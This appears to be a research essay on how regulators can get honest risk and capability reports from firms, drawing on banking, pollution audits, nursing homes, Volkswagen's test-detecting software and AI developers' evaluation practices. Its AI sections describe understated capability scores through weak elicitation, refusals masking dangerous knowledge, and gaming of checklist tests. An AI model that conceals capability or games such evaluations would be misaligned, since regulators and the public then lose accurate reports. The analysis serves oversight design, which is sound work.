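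Applying this to a product launch is difficult. The overseer has to know how much the firm values approval compared with accuracy. If approval were worth 0.16 instead of 0.09, a bar of 70% would let through every case with a true chance above 30%. If it were worth more than 0.36, no bar would work, because a firm with a true chance just below 40% would be willing to claim 100%. Launching a major AI model is probably worth far more to its developer than any payment a regulator would offer for an accurate forecast, so no bar is likely to work for most such launches. The overseer could then make claiming 100% less attractive by approving only a random selection of the firms that claim it.

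The regulator also could not easily catch the inflated forecasts afterwards. It would need on the order of 100 outcomes to detect an exaggeration of ten percentage points and 10,000 to detect one of a single point, because the number required scales with the inverse square of the exaggeration. A developer that releases a few models a year would not produce that many.

### Competing banks that share warnings

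*Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) applies a scoring rule to competing firms. In its model, banks pool information about suspicious payments to detect money laundering. All benefit from better detection, but a bank that reports more risk faces more investigations, reveals information to competitors and annoys customers with delays and frozen accounts. Each bank therefore prefers to report less risk than it sees and rely on the others. Stronger competition makes this underreporting worse because customers leave more readily.

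The proposed scheme uses the Brier score to give each bank credit for every payment whose status investigators later confirm, with more credit for early warnings. If a bank believes three payments have a 60%, 70% and 80% chance of being illegal, reporting those probabilities honestly earns it 2.39 units of credit on average. Cutting each reported probability by a fifth reduces this to 2.33 by the Brier formula, although Ni and colleagues print 2.357.

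Honest reporting is an equilibrium under three main conditions. The value of the credit must exceed the cost of reporting. The chance that the truth comes out must not depend on the bank's own report. Investigations must respond to the combined reports of many banks, so that no single bank can reduce its costs much by staying quiet. With *m* banks, each bank's remaining incentive to distort its report is proportional to 1/*m*.

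Frontier AI developers fit these conditions poorly. There are few of them, so each has a large influence on any combined assessment. If reporting a low risk also leads to fewer inspections, a firm that hides a problem makes it less likely that anyone will discover it. The scoring rule is then applied to a sample of outcomes that makes the firm look safer than it is.

The "backfiring mandate" of the title refers to sharing without such credit. When competition is strong enough, banks that pool their information voluntarily do worse than banks working alone, because they bear the costs of sharing while the combined system learns from distorted reports. Compulsory full sharing can also do worse than the credit scheme when competitive costs are high. In simulations, banks working alone achieved 54% of the best possible welfare, compulsory sharing without credit 56%, and the credit scheme 87%.

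Ni and colleagues separately tested the effect of modest underreporting on 1.4 million artificial transactions. Banks working alone missed 21.9% of illegal payments. Honest sharing reduced this to 10.4%, but when the researchers scaled down what each bank shared by a fifth, the system missed 19.8% and lost most of the benefit of sharing. The researchers imposed this distortion themselves, so the test does not show how much real banks would underreport.

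### Letting firms bet on their own products

Instead of asking for a firm's score, a regulator could also make the firm bet on the outcome of an independent test. Suppose a developer must pay 10 units to enter the market and receives a licence worth 12 if its model passes. A developer that knows its model has a 90% chance of passing expects to receive 10.8 units and enters, while one with a 50% chance expects 6 and stays out. The regulator can then infer from the developer's decision whether it thinks its model is likely to pass, which the developer might not have reported honestly.

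Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask when such a system can work perfectly, keeping out every developer that breaks the rules and attracting every one that follows them. The regulator sees only how a model behaves on a sample of cases, while the developer knows how it behaves in general. They prove that a perfect system exists if and only if the failing results form a *credal set*, a term from the theory of imprecise probability. The main requirement is that any random mixture of failing models must also fail. (The set must also include its own boundary.)

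Many sensible rules violate this. Suppose a chatbot must refuse at least 70% of dangerous chemistry requests and at least 70% of dangerous hacking requests. One model refuses 95% of the first kind and 55% of the second, and another does the reverse. Both models fail, but a developer can pass by sending each request to one of the two at random, because the combined service refuses 75% of each kind.

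However the regulator adjusts the payments, it has to let in some developers that fail or keep out some that pass. The value of a licence to a developer with the mixture is the average of its value with each of the two models. If a developer could not recover the entry fee with either model alone, it cannot recover it with the mixture. An honest developer with a single model that refuses 75% of each kind cannot recover the fee either, because its test results look the same as the mixture's.

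A minimum for the overall refusal rate does not have this problem, since two models below 70% cannot average more than 70%. The problem comes from requiring several things at once, and Singh and colleagues warn that checklists typically cause it. A regulator might reasonably keep its checklist and accept some mistakes. The analysis treats each developer separately, so it leaves out pressure from rivals.

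### Comparing what firms have learned privately

The airline manager's rule fails partly because both travelers know what the antiques are worth, so neither learns anything from the other's claim. Comparing reports works better when each firm has its own private evidence about the same thing. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed this for auctions in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (1988). If the bidders' private values are correlated, a seller can offer each bidder a side bet on what the others will report. With well-designed bets, bidders report their values truthfully and the seller captures the whole gain from trade.

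Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced *peer prediction* in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). It applies a similar idea to opinions that nobody can check. Each person's report is treated as a forecast of another person's, and a proper scoring rule sets the payment.

For example, suppose developers A and B test similar models for the same risk, which is equally likely to be high or low, and each test is right 80% of the time. If one firm finds a high risk, the probability that the other does too is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. If it finds a low risk, the probability that the other finds a high one is 32%. The regulator therefore treats a report of "high" as a 68% forecast that the other firm will report "high", and a report of "low" as a 32% forecast, and scores each accordingly. If B is honest and A has found a high risk, A earns about 0.78 on average by reporting "high"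 and 0.65 by reporting "low". Honesty by both firms is an equilibrium, even though the regulator has not tested either model.

Honest reporting is not the only equilibrium. If both firms always say "low", each earns about 0.90, which is more than they would earn by reporting honestly. They would not need a secret agreement, because "low" also brings lighter duties. This is the collusion objection, and it is especially serious for a small group of companies that know each other well. Lovén and Tarkoma make a related point about several reporters with correlated information. If all of them exaggerate by the same amount, their reports look like honest reports about a better situation. Unusual bunching at the approval bar could still reveal the exaggeration, but only if there were many reporters and the regulator knew what an honest spread looked like.

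The payments can also become impractically large. In the example, a firm that falsely reports "low" loses 0.13 units of score, so each unit would have to be worth about eight times what the firm gains from lighter duties. If the tests were right only 55% of the time, the firms could learn almost nothing about each other from their results. A lie would then lose a firm only 0.0001 units, and the payments would have to be about 1,300 times larger. The regulator also has to know how accurate the tests are, and it may not know this for a new kind of danger.

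### What an auditor gains from looking

The probability that an audit finds a misstatement depends on how hard the auditor looks. A careful audit of an advanced AI system needs expensive tools and skilled staff, and a government may be unable to tell a careful auditor from a careless one. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) ask in *Both Eyes Open* how the government should pay private auditors in that case.

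In one model, careful auditing costs 1 unit more than careless auditing. A careful auditor detects an unsafe company 60% of the time and a careless one never does. AI companies see whether their auditor is careful before deciding whether to develop their systems safely, so they can be safe always, never, or only when the auditor is careful. Auditors and companies tend to copy whichever of their peers earn the most.

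One possible solution is to pay auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. Another, which Bova and colleagues call a *vigilant incentive*, is for the government to pay every auditor but take the money back if it discovers unsafe behaviour that the auditor missed. The table shows what auditors earn under each scheme when the bounty or payment is 1.2.

| AI companies are | Bounty, careful auditor | Bounty, careless auditor | Vigilant, careful auditor | Vigilant, careless auditor |
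|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never safe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row shows why bounties fail. A careful auditor makes the companies behave safely, so it catches nobody and collects no bounty. It loses the full cost of its investment however large the bounty is, so auditors learn to be careless and the companies become unsafe again. Under the vigilant incentive, a careful auditor keeps its payment because the companies behave safely. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of careful work, which is 1 here.

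The other two rows show the limits of this remedy. If companies are safe regardless, a careless auditor earns more, so auditors can grow complacent and unsafe behaviour can return. If companies are never safe, a careful auditor misses so many violations that it loses its payment too often. In the simulations, many auditors become careful where this would benefit society, but not all do. A larger payment would lead more of them to be careful, but it would also slow down companies whose products pose little risk.

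The government also needs a way to discover what the auditors missed, so it cannot leave all of its monitoring to them. The published version of the model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) reports that reducing the auditors to about 10 made no difference, but reducing the companies to about 10 weakened the benefit. The Future of Life Institute's index of leading developers covered nine companies.

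## Misreporting in laboratory tests and in other regulated industries

The students who played the traveler's dilemma had no true value to misstate, and the theory of audits and fines assumes that a firm misstates its score whenever it gains from doing so. In experiments where people have a true value to report, many report it honestly even though nobody could catch them lying. Yet banks, factories, nursing homes and a carmaker have all sent regulators scores that were better than the truth. The evidence of misreporting is stronger where an outsider could measure the true value more accurately.

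### A die roll that nobody else sees

Between 2004 and 2007, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi asked students in Zurich to roll a die in private and report the first number (*Lies in Disguise*, 2008). Students who reported 1 to 5 earned that many Swiss francs, and those who reported 6 earned nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room, and students could roll again as often as they liked, so the number left showing did not reveal the first roll. The experimenters could not identify individual liars, but they knew that honest reports from a large group would spread evenly, with about 16.7% at each payoff.

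The 389 students who took part for the first time reported the following.

| Payoff claimed (francs) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of students | 6.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 27.2% | 35.0% |

A roll of 6 paid nothing, so the 6.4% of students who reported one were presumably honest. A 6 comes up one time in six, which suggests that about six times as many students, or 39%, were honest whatever they rolled. A 5 paid the most, and the surplus of reported 5s implies that at most 22% of students would always claim the maximum. More students than expected also reported a 4, so some lied but claimed less than the top payoff.

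The students claimed an average of about 3.52 francs. Honest reports would have averaged 2.50 and lying without restraint would have paid 5, so the students took about 41% of the possible gain from lying.

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi suggest that partial liars want to disguise their lies. When 41 newcomers guessed what others had reported, they expected on average that 28% would claim 5 but only 17% would claim 4, almost exactly the share honest reporting would produce. A claim of 4 therefore aroused little suspicion. A firm with a true safety score of 85 might likewise report 93 instead of 100, and a regulator that looked only for implausibly high scores would miss it.

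Some of the restraint had causes other than honesty. In another version of the experiment, 34 students chose a payoff from 0 to 5 francs without rolling anything, and 15% of them still took less than the maximum, perhaps to avoid seeming greedy.

Neither tripling the payoffs nor hiding each student's claim even from the experimenters made a clear difference. But among 111 students who took part twice, the share claiming 4 or 5 rose from 52% the first time to 77% the second. By the same method, an estimated 27% only were honest the second time, and up to 42% were prepared to claim the maximum. If experience has the same effect on the staff who prepare a firm's annual safety score, honest first reports may not predict honest later ones.

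*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) later combined 429 versions of such experiments from 90 papers, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In the Zurich game, that would mean an average claim of about 3.1 francs, so the Zurich students lied somewhat more than usual. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want both to be honest and to appear honest.

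The participants in these laboratory tests acted alone and for small sums. In a firm, an engineer can block a false score by refusing to sign it, but a manager who wants that score can give the job to someone more willing.

### Whether competition makes people lie more

The students in Zurich were not competing against anyone. Competition could increase lying because winning pays more, or because people enjoy beating someone. *Lying in competitive environments* (Dato, Feess and Nieken, 2024) reports an online experiment designed to separate these two reasons.

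Each participant privately saw a lottery result, "high" or "low", and reported it. In the contest, two participants competed for a prize. The one who reported the higher result won, and a random draw settled ties. Falsely reporting "high" raised a participant's chance of winning by 50 percentage points, from 0% to 50% if the rival reported "high" and from 50% to 100% if the rival reported "low". In the individual version, a random draw replaced the rival, but lying raised the chance of winning by the same amount. A third version added a passive bystander, who lost whenever the participant won.

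| Version | Is there a rival who can lie? | Does somebody else lose? | Share reporting "high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest | Yes | Yes | 57.4% |
| Individual | No | No | 53.9% |
| Bystander | No | Yes | 49.6% |

The difference between the contest and the individual version was not statistically significant, so the experiment did not establish that competition increases lying overall when the money is held constant. The difference between the contest and the bystander version was significant, which Dato and colleagues attribute to a desire to win. They expect this desire to be stronger in real competition, where people care more about outperforming a rival than in a lottery, but they did not test this.

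In experiments without such a design, competition usually changes the payoffs too. Conrads, Irlenbusch and colleagues (2014), in *Honesty in tournaments*, turned the die-roll game into a two-player tournament and found more honesty when the gap between the winner's and the loser's prizes was small. Similarly, claims in the traveler's dilemma stayed mostly high when R, the bonus and penalty, was small.

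Dato and colleagues also review earlier experiments in which participants reported their own performance on a task. In Belot and Schröder's experiment, four people competed for a single €50 prize, and they cheated more than people who earned a fixed amount for each correct answer. Schwieren and Weichselbaumer found no significant difference in cheating overall when six people competed at solving mazes, although the weaker performers cheated more in the contest. With six contestants, participants may have thought they had little chance of winning even if they cheated.

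Dishonest people may also be more likely to enter competitions. Faravelli, Friesen and Gangadharan (2014), in *Selection, Tournaments, and Dishonesty*, found that competition increased dishonesty when they assigned participants to a payment scheme at random. When participants could choose their scheme, the more dishonest ones chose competition more often. A competitive industry could therefore have more misreporting partly because it attracts more dishonest people.

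The largest test of the question, *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023), randomly assigned 18,123 participants to 45 online experiments, each designed by a different research team and run in a competitive and a non-competitive version. In one design, participants earned £0.10 for each puzzle they said they had solved, and those in the competitive version earned another £0.70 if they reported more than a randomly chosen rival. About half of the designs measured cheating or deception, and the others measured generosity or donations to charity.

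Competition made behaviour slightly worse on average, by 0.086 of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen competitor would have behaved less morally than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52% of the time. Four of the 45 designs found a clear harmful effect by the project's strict standard, and one found a clear beneficial effect. The results varied so much that Huber and colleagues expect a single new design to give anything from a moderate harmful effect (−0.48) to a smaller beneficial one (0.31).

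Any single experiment on competition and lying, including the one by Dato and colleagues, is therefore weak evidence about competition in general. The participants in the 45 designs were also strangers competing online for small prizes, whereas AI developers know their rivals. The safest conclusion for a regulator is that the money at stake deserves more attention than rivalry.

### Banks that report their own risk

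Banks report their *value-at-risk* (VaR), the trading loss that a bank expects to exceed on only one day in a hundred. Each bank calculates its VaR with its own model and must hold capital (funding from its owners that can absorb losses) in proportion to it. A lower VaR reduces the bank's costs by letting it hold less capital, much as a lower capability score can spare an AI developer some duties.

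Under the Basel rules, an international set of banking standards, supervisors compare a bank's value at risk (VaR) with its actual losses. A day when the bank loses more than its VaR is called an *exception*. The required capital is the VaR times a multiplier that rises with the number of exceptions in the past year (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017, *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*).

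| Exceptions in the past year | 0–4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 3.00 | 3.40 | 3.50 | 3.65 | 3.75 | 3.85 | 4.00 |

We can estimate how well this deters a false report by assuming that daily results are independent and follow a bell-shaped curve. An honest bank then averages 2.5 exceptions in a year of 250 trading days and has about an 11% chance of five or more through bad luck. A bank that understates its VaR by 12% averages five exceptions but still has about a 44% chance of four or fewer.

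Averaged over all these possibilities, the bank that understates its risk needs about 4% less capital than an honest one. The multiplier offsets about two-thirds of the saving. A bank that understates its VaR by more than 25% would save capital even at the highest multiplier. The calculation leaves out supervisors' other powers, such as ordering a bank to correct its model.

Begley and colleagues tested whether banks respond to the incentive. They found that when a bank's equity capital fell, making additional capital more valuable to it, it had substantially more exceptions in the following quarter. In their 2014 draft, a fall of one standard deviation in equity led to three times as many exceptions. The effect was strongest when the financial system was under stress and among banks with large trading businesses.

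Exceptions can also have innocent causes. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m* reports that exceptions at large US banks reached their highest level since 2021 during one quarter of 2025, after new tariffs caused weeks of market turmoil. A model built on data from calmer markets can fail in such a period even if the bank did not intend to deceive anyone. To separate intent from error, Begley and colleagues used a point in the rules where a bank's expected gain from underreporting changes sharply. Banks' reports also changed at that point, which honest error would not explain.

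Daily trading results provide a quick check on a bank's figures, but loans can take years to go bad. In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) studied individual loans in Germany, where banks gradually moved to capital requirements based on their own estimates of credit risk. They could compare each bank's estimates with later defaults, and loans under the new system with loans under the old one.

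Actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the banks had predicted, according to the 2016 version of the study. At that rate of error, if a bank predicted ten defaults among 1,000 loans, 15 to 20 would default. Loans made under the new system had higher default and loss rates than other loans, yet banks gave them lower risk weights, which determine how much capital a loan requires.

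Banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk when they underreported it. This evidence helps separate misreporting from honest error. AI developers may leave similar evidence if they tell customers one thing about a model's abilities and regulators another.

The published study also found that banks that gained more from underreporting did more of it, and concluded that large banks benefited from the new system at the expense of smaller ones. A false score can therefore give a firm an advantage over its rivals even when the regulator judges each firm separately.

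### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Outside auditors do not prevent misreporting if the firms choose and pay them. The Indian state of Gujarat required polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported them to the state's regulator. An auditor who reported a violation risked losing the customer.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on this system, which they published in 2013. They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups of roughly equal size. One group continued to choose and pay its own auditors. For the other group, the researchers changed four things:

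- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy, as judged by these repeat measurements.

In the unchanged group, which kept the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. When the engineers repeated the measurements, they found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit. Like the students who claimed 4 francs, the auditors chose numbers that would pass without standing out, but the resulting cluster revealed misreporting in the group as a whole.

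Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. The factories also reduced their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. Factories had more reason to clean up once they could no longer count on their auditors for a passing report.

Like the vigilant incentive that Bova and colleagues proposed for AI auditors, the reform paid auditors their fee whatever they found and then checked their work. But the factories got all the changes at once, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. A regulator that copied only the random assignment of auditors, for example, might not get the same result.

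The trial provides the strongest evidence among these cases because random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups differed in some other way, and because the engineers could measure the same chimneys soon after the auditors did.

### Nursing homes competing for stars

American nursing homes more closely resemble firms competing on a published safety score. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs health insurance for older people, gives each home one to five stars on a public website. Patients, doctors and insurers use the stars to choose between homes, so a higher rating can bring in more business.

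During the years that researchers studied, a nursing home's star rating began with an inspection. Only the top 10% of homes in each state could receive five stars for this part, according to Chief Healthcare Executive's *In reality, many of them are not really providing five-star services*. The agency then adjusted the rating using two measures that the homes reported themselves, staffing and quality of care. Brookings' *Five star ratings for sub par service* points out that a home with three stars from its inspection could reach five through its own reports.

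Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2018), in *Winning at All Costs*, looked for inflated self-reported scores at 1,219 California nursing homes, using ratings from 2009 to 2013, financial records and patients' complaints. If homes reported honestly, we might expect their self-reported measures to rise and fall with their inspection results. The researchers found little correlation between the two, either at the same time or later, according to HealthExec's *How nursing homes may be gaming Medicare star ratings*. This suggests inflation but doesn't prove it, since inspectors may look at different aspects of care.

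To estimate how many nursing homes inflated their ratings, the researchers first identified a group that showed no sign of it. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, they used this group to build a statistical model that predicted the highest rating each of the other homes could plausibly deserve, and flagged any home rated higher. They concluded that 6% to 8.5% of homes, or about 73 to 104, had inflated their reports. Misreporting was more common among larger and for-profit homes, according to UConn Today's *Some Nursing Homes are Inflating Their Medicare Ratings*.

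The method misses homes that exaggerate but stay below their predicted maximum, and it may flag homes that really are exceptional. Nobody checked the estimate by counting the nurses, so it is less certain than the result from Gujarat.

As in the earlier game between two firms with safety scores, inflating a score benefits a home because buyers favour the higher number and most cannot check it. But the estimated share of homes that inflate is far below the game's prediction that every firm would. Some homes may fear discovery or value honesty, and others may already have five stars or no spare beds to fill. The study does not separate these explanations.

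In 2018 the agency reduced nursing homes' discretion over one of the measures, staffing, when it began to calculate that rating from payroll records. An auditor can check these records against wages paid.

### Volkswagen's test software

Volkswagen sent regulators emissions figures that its cars had achieved, but only under test conditions. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software in diesel cars that detected an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and the length of the drive. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

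Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its cars worldwide contained software designed to cheat emissions tests. In 2017 it pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, in addition to much larger sums for customers and civil claims.

An auditor who repeated the official test would have confirmed Volkswagen's result every time. In the audit model, this means the chance of detection was close to zero, so no fine on the reported figure would have deterred the company. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by fitting portable equipment to the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The European Union later added a road test to its approval procedure, which makes it harder for software to distinguish a test from normal use.

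Volkswagen used software that recognized when a car was being tested. A regulator can counter this method only by making the test resemble ordinary use or by examining the software, whereas it can counter weak elicitation by repeating the test with better tools.

### Measuring the true score of an AI system

AI developers have much the same motive to misreport as banks and nursing homes, and they similarly know more than their regulators. The main difference is how an outsider could check the reports.

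| Case | What the outsider compared with the report | Main weakness of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Trading risk | Daily gains and losses | Market turmoil also causes exceptions |
| Loan risk | Later defaults | Defaults can take years to appear |
| Gujarat factories | Repeat measurements at the same factory | Emissions change from day to day |
| Nursing homes | Inspections and a statistical prediction | The prediction may be wrong |
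| Volkswagen | Emissions on the road | Driving conditions vary |
| AI capability score | A second test with better elicitation | An even better test might find more |
| AI safety score | New attempts to get around the safeguards | Nobody can try every method |

An AI model's measured ability depends on the tester's skill, unlike a reading of nitrogen oxides from an exhaust pipe taken with a working instrument. If a developer reports a capability score of 30 and an outside team obtains 60, a regulator would need other evidence, such as internal messages or earlier test results, to tell whether the developer misreported its score or tested the model less skilfully.

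Later events also reveal less about whether an AI developer's report was accurate. A bank's VaR can be checked about 250 times a year, and a lender may have thousands of loans to check its estimates against. Severe accidents with an AI system should be much rarer. If a developer reports a 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophe when the true chance is 1%, there is still a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one. That chance would be 99% if the report were true, so a clean record would hardly show which figure was right.

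Statistical methods for detecting groups of liars also don't work well for AI developers, because there are too few of them to compare. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi had hundreds of reports and the nursing-home researchers had more than a thousand homes, while a regulator would have only about nine leading AI developers.

In other ways, AI is easier to check. A regulator with access to a model can rerun the same 200 dangerous requests within hours and also test it with new ones, whereas nobody can go back and count the staff at a nursing home on a day three years ago. Falsified results on a fixed test should be relatively easy to catch if the regulator can obtain the exact version the developer tested. Developers update their models often, so the regulator may have to require them to keep old versions.

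The evidence from other industries is probably incomplete too, because researchers could study misreporting only where they had an independent measure of the truth. The lack of similar findings about AI scores is therefore not evidence that developers report them honestly. Neither the 6% figure for nursing homes nor the 52-point gap for Gujarat's factories can serve as an estimate for AI, because the incentives and checks differed too much even between those two cases.

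## What AI developers report, and what the law does about false reports

AI developers often publish scores that differ widely from what other testers find for the same model, even when each score is accurate for the test that produced it. This makes it hard to tell whether a developer meant to mislead. It also makes the new AI statutes hard to enforce, because they mainly punish false or misleading information, and an accurate score from a weak test may be neither.

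### How far a score can move without a false statement

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, built RE-Bench to measure how well models do AI research. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and a score of 1 means matching an expert's solution. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) compares two results on part of this test. Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for its model Sonnet 3.6, while METR had earlier obtained 0.51. That difference of 0.30 is ten times the improvement Anthropic reported for its next model, Sonnet 3.7, which scored 0.24.

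Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse but accepts that there may be a good reason for the difference.

These models are now old, but testers still have to decide how many attempts to allow. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. A single attempt may be a fair test for a user who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. But a researcher can often run a model ten times and keep the best result, so several attempts better show what the model could do in a laboratory.

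Poor elicitation had an even larger effect on some of Meta's tests of hacking ability. When other researchers repeated one set of these tests with better methods, the model's score rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman adds that the model still wasn't dangerous, so Meta's conclusion was right even though its test could not support it.

The software around a model can matter just as much. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model must work out how unfamiliar environments function. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard *harness*, the software that connects any developer's model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing which information the model can see.

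Both scores are accurate. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other developers' models, so it is more useful to a buyer choosing between products. The 99.9% score is more useful to a regulator who wants to know the most a model can do, because it is closer to the true score as defined for a capability test. If stricter duties began at 80% on a similar test, a developer could avoid them by truthfully reporting the result from the standard harness.

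A developer can also publish an accurate score without saying what score would be dangerous. According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI argued that its models did not have dangerous hacking abilities partly because they could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level challenges. One of its systems solved 70% of the challenges, and OpenAI did not say how many would be sufficient. Anthropic said in its Sonnet 3.7 report that one biology test had become too easy for its results to rule out danger. Its report on the next generation of models said only that they scored below the threshold on that test. Unless a developer publishes its threshold in advance, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer changed it.

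### Results with and without safeguards

A low score on a test of dangerous chemistry can mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that it refuses to answer. Suppose a model could answer 75% of the questions correctly but refuses 90% of them at random. It will score about 7.5%, and its developer can present that accurate number as evidence of low capability. Anyone who finds a way around the refusals can get correct answers to 75% of the questions.

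*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers test two versions of each model. The "pre-mitigation" version has no safeguards and never refuses, so testing it shows what the model can do. Testing the "post-mitigation" version, which has the safeguards that ordinary users will encounter, shows how well those safeguards work. The two results combine to give four cases.

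| | Safeguarded version refuses dangerous requests | Safeguarded version complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability without safeguards** | Low risk, probably even if anyone can download the model | May be safe now, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |
| **Dangerous ability without safeguards** | May be safe if users can reach it only through the company's own service | Not ready for any release |

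To show why both results matter, Bowen and colleagues tested four models that were current at the time. They had no access to the versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough for the models to answer. They then measured how often the models complied with 39 open-ended requests that were closer to asking for help with a chemical weapon.

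| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | About 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | About 45% | 10–15% |

A regulator would group o1 with Claude and Gemini on compliance rates alone, but with GPT-4o on accuracy alone. With a limit of 60% on accuracy, o1 falls into the bottom left case, where the developer has to stop people from stealing the model or removing its safeguards. Bowen and colleagues stress that these numbers illustrate the method and do not settle whether the models are safe. With only 39 requests, one response can move a compliance rate by about 2.6 percentage points.

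Researchers found in early 2025 that OpenAI had reported dangerous-capability results for both safeguarded and low-refusal versions of o1. Anthropic reported capability tests on a low-refusal version without saying how often it refused, while Google reported only on the safeguarded version of Gemini 1.5. Meta summarised its tests for chemical, biological and similar weapons in one sentence that did not specify which version it had tested. DeepSeek and Alibaba reported no dangerous-capability results for either type of version. The leading developers' reporting has since improved. By summer 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all documented tests on versions trained not to refuse, according to the Future of Life Institute.

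One objection is that a developer needs only one convincing argument, so if a model has no dangerous knowledge, it shouldn't matter whether it refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that the refusal rate still indicates whether the same safeguards will protect a more capable successor. Another objection is that a version without safeguards is dangerous to create and store. They accept this risk but think strict access controls can manage it. They would also let developers give sensitive details to a government body and publish only whether the model crossed a threshold.

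Reporting both results would close off one way to lower a capability score, but it would not prevent weak elicitation.

### What the reports show about intent

Weak elicitation and selective disclosure usually help the developer, but they also save time and money, so a developer in a hurry would take the same shortcuts without wishing to deceive anyone. Stein-Perlman says he cherry-picked his examples of poor elicitation because developers publish too little for a systematic study. DeepMind also raised its own score from 0.15 to 0.72, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to understate capability.

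Developers sometimes report findings that seem to go against their own interests. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution. "High" and "Critical" are levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its own rules for dangerous capabilities. In August, the company announced that it could not rule out that the unreleased Astra was "Critical". On 1 September, it designated Astra "Critical" and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities. In 2025, Anthropic similarly announced that its Opus 4 model might have dangerous biological capabilities.

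These announcements are some evidence of honesty, since a firm that wanted only to avoid duties would not have made them. That evidence is limited because the announcements can also benefit the developer. A "Critical" rating advertises a very capable product to customers and investors, and it protects the developer from being accused, after an accident, of staying silent about a known danger. The developer also wrote the duties that follow from the rating, so it can predict how burdensome they will be and change them later. A firm could also be candid about a model's level while distorting the individual scores behind it.

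None of these cases shows that a developer deliberately reported a score it believed to be false. To show that, an investigator would need evidence like the German banks' interest rates, which revealed that the banks expected more defaults than they had reported. For an AI developer, this might be an internal test with a higher score, or a sales presentation in which the developer promised abilities missing from its safety report. The published evidence supports only the conclusion that developers have repeatedly understated what their models can do, and that outsiders usually cannot find out why.

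### What the transparency and safety indices measure

Several organisations compare developers' public reports. For its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. It also sent a survey to the nine companies, and five returned it. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0. The table shows the overall scores and the scores for the three areas most closely related to reporting.

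| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

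Every company except Meta and xAI did better at sharing information than at assessing risk or writing safety frameworks. Meta did best on its framework, and xAI received the same grade for its framework and information sharing. The reviewers found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. Outside experts had tested some models, but DeepMind and OpenAI had offered to pay theirs. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testing finished only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time.

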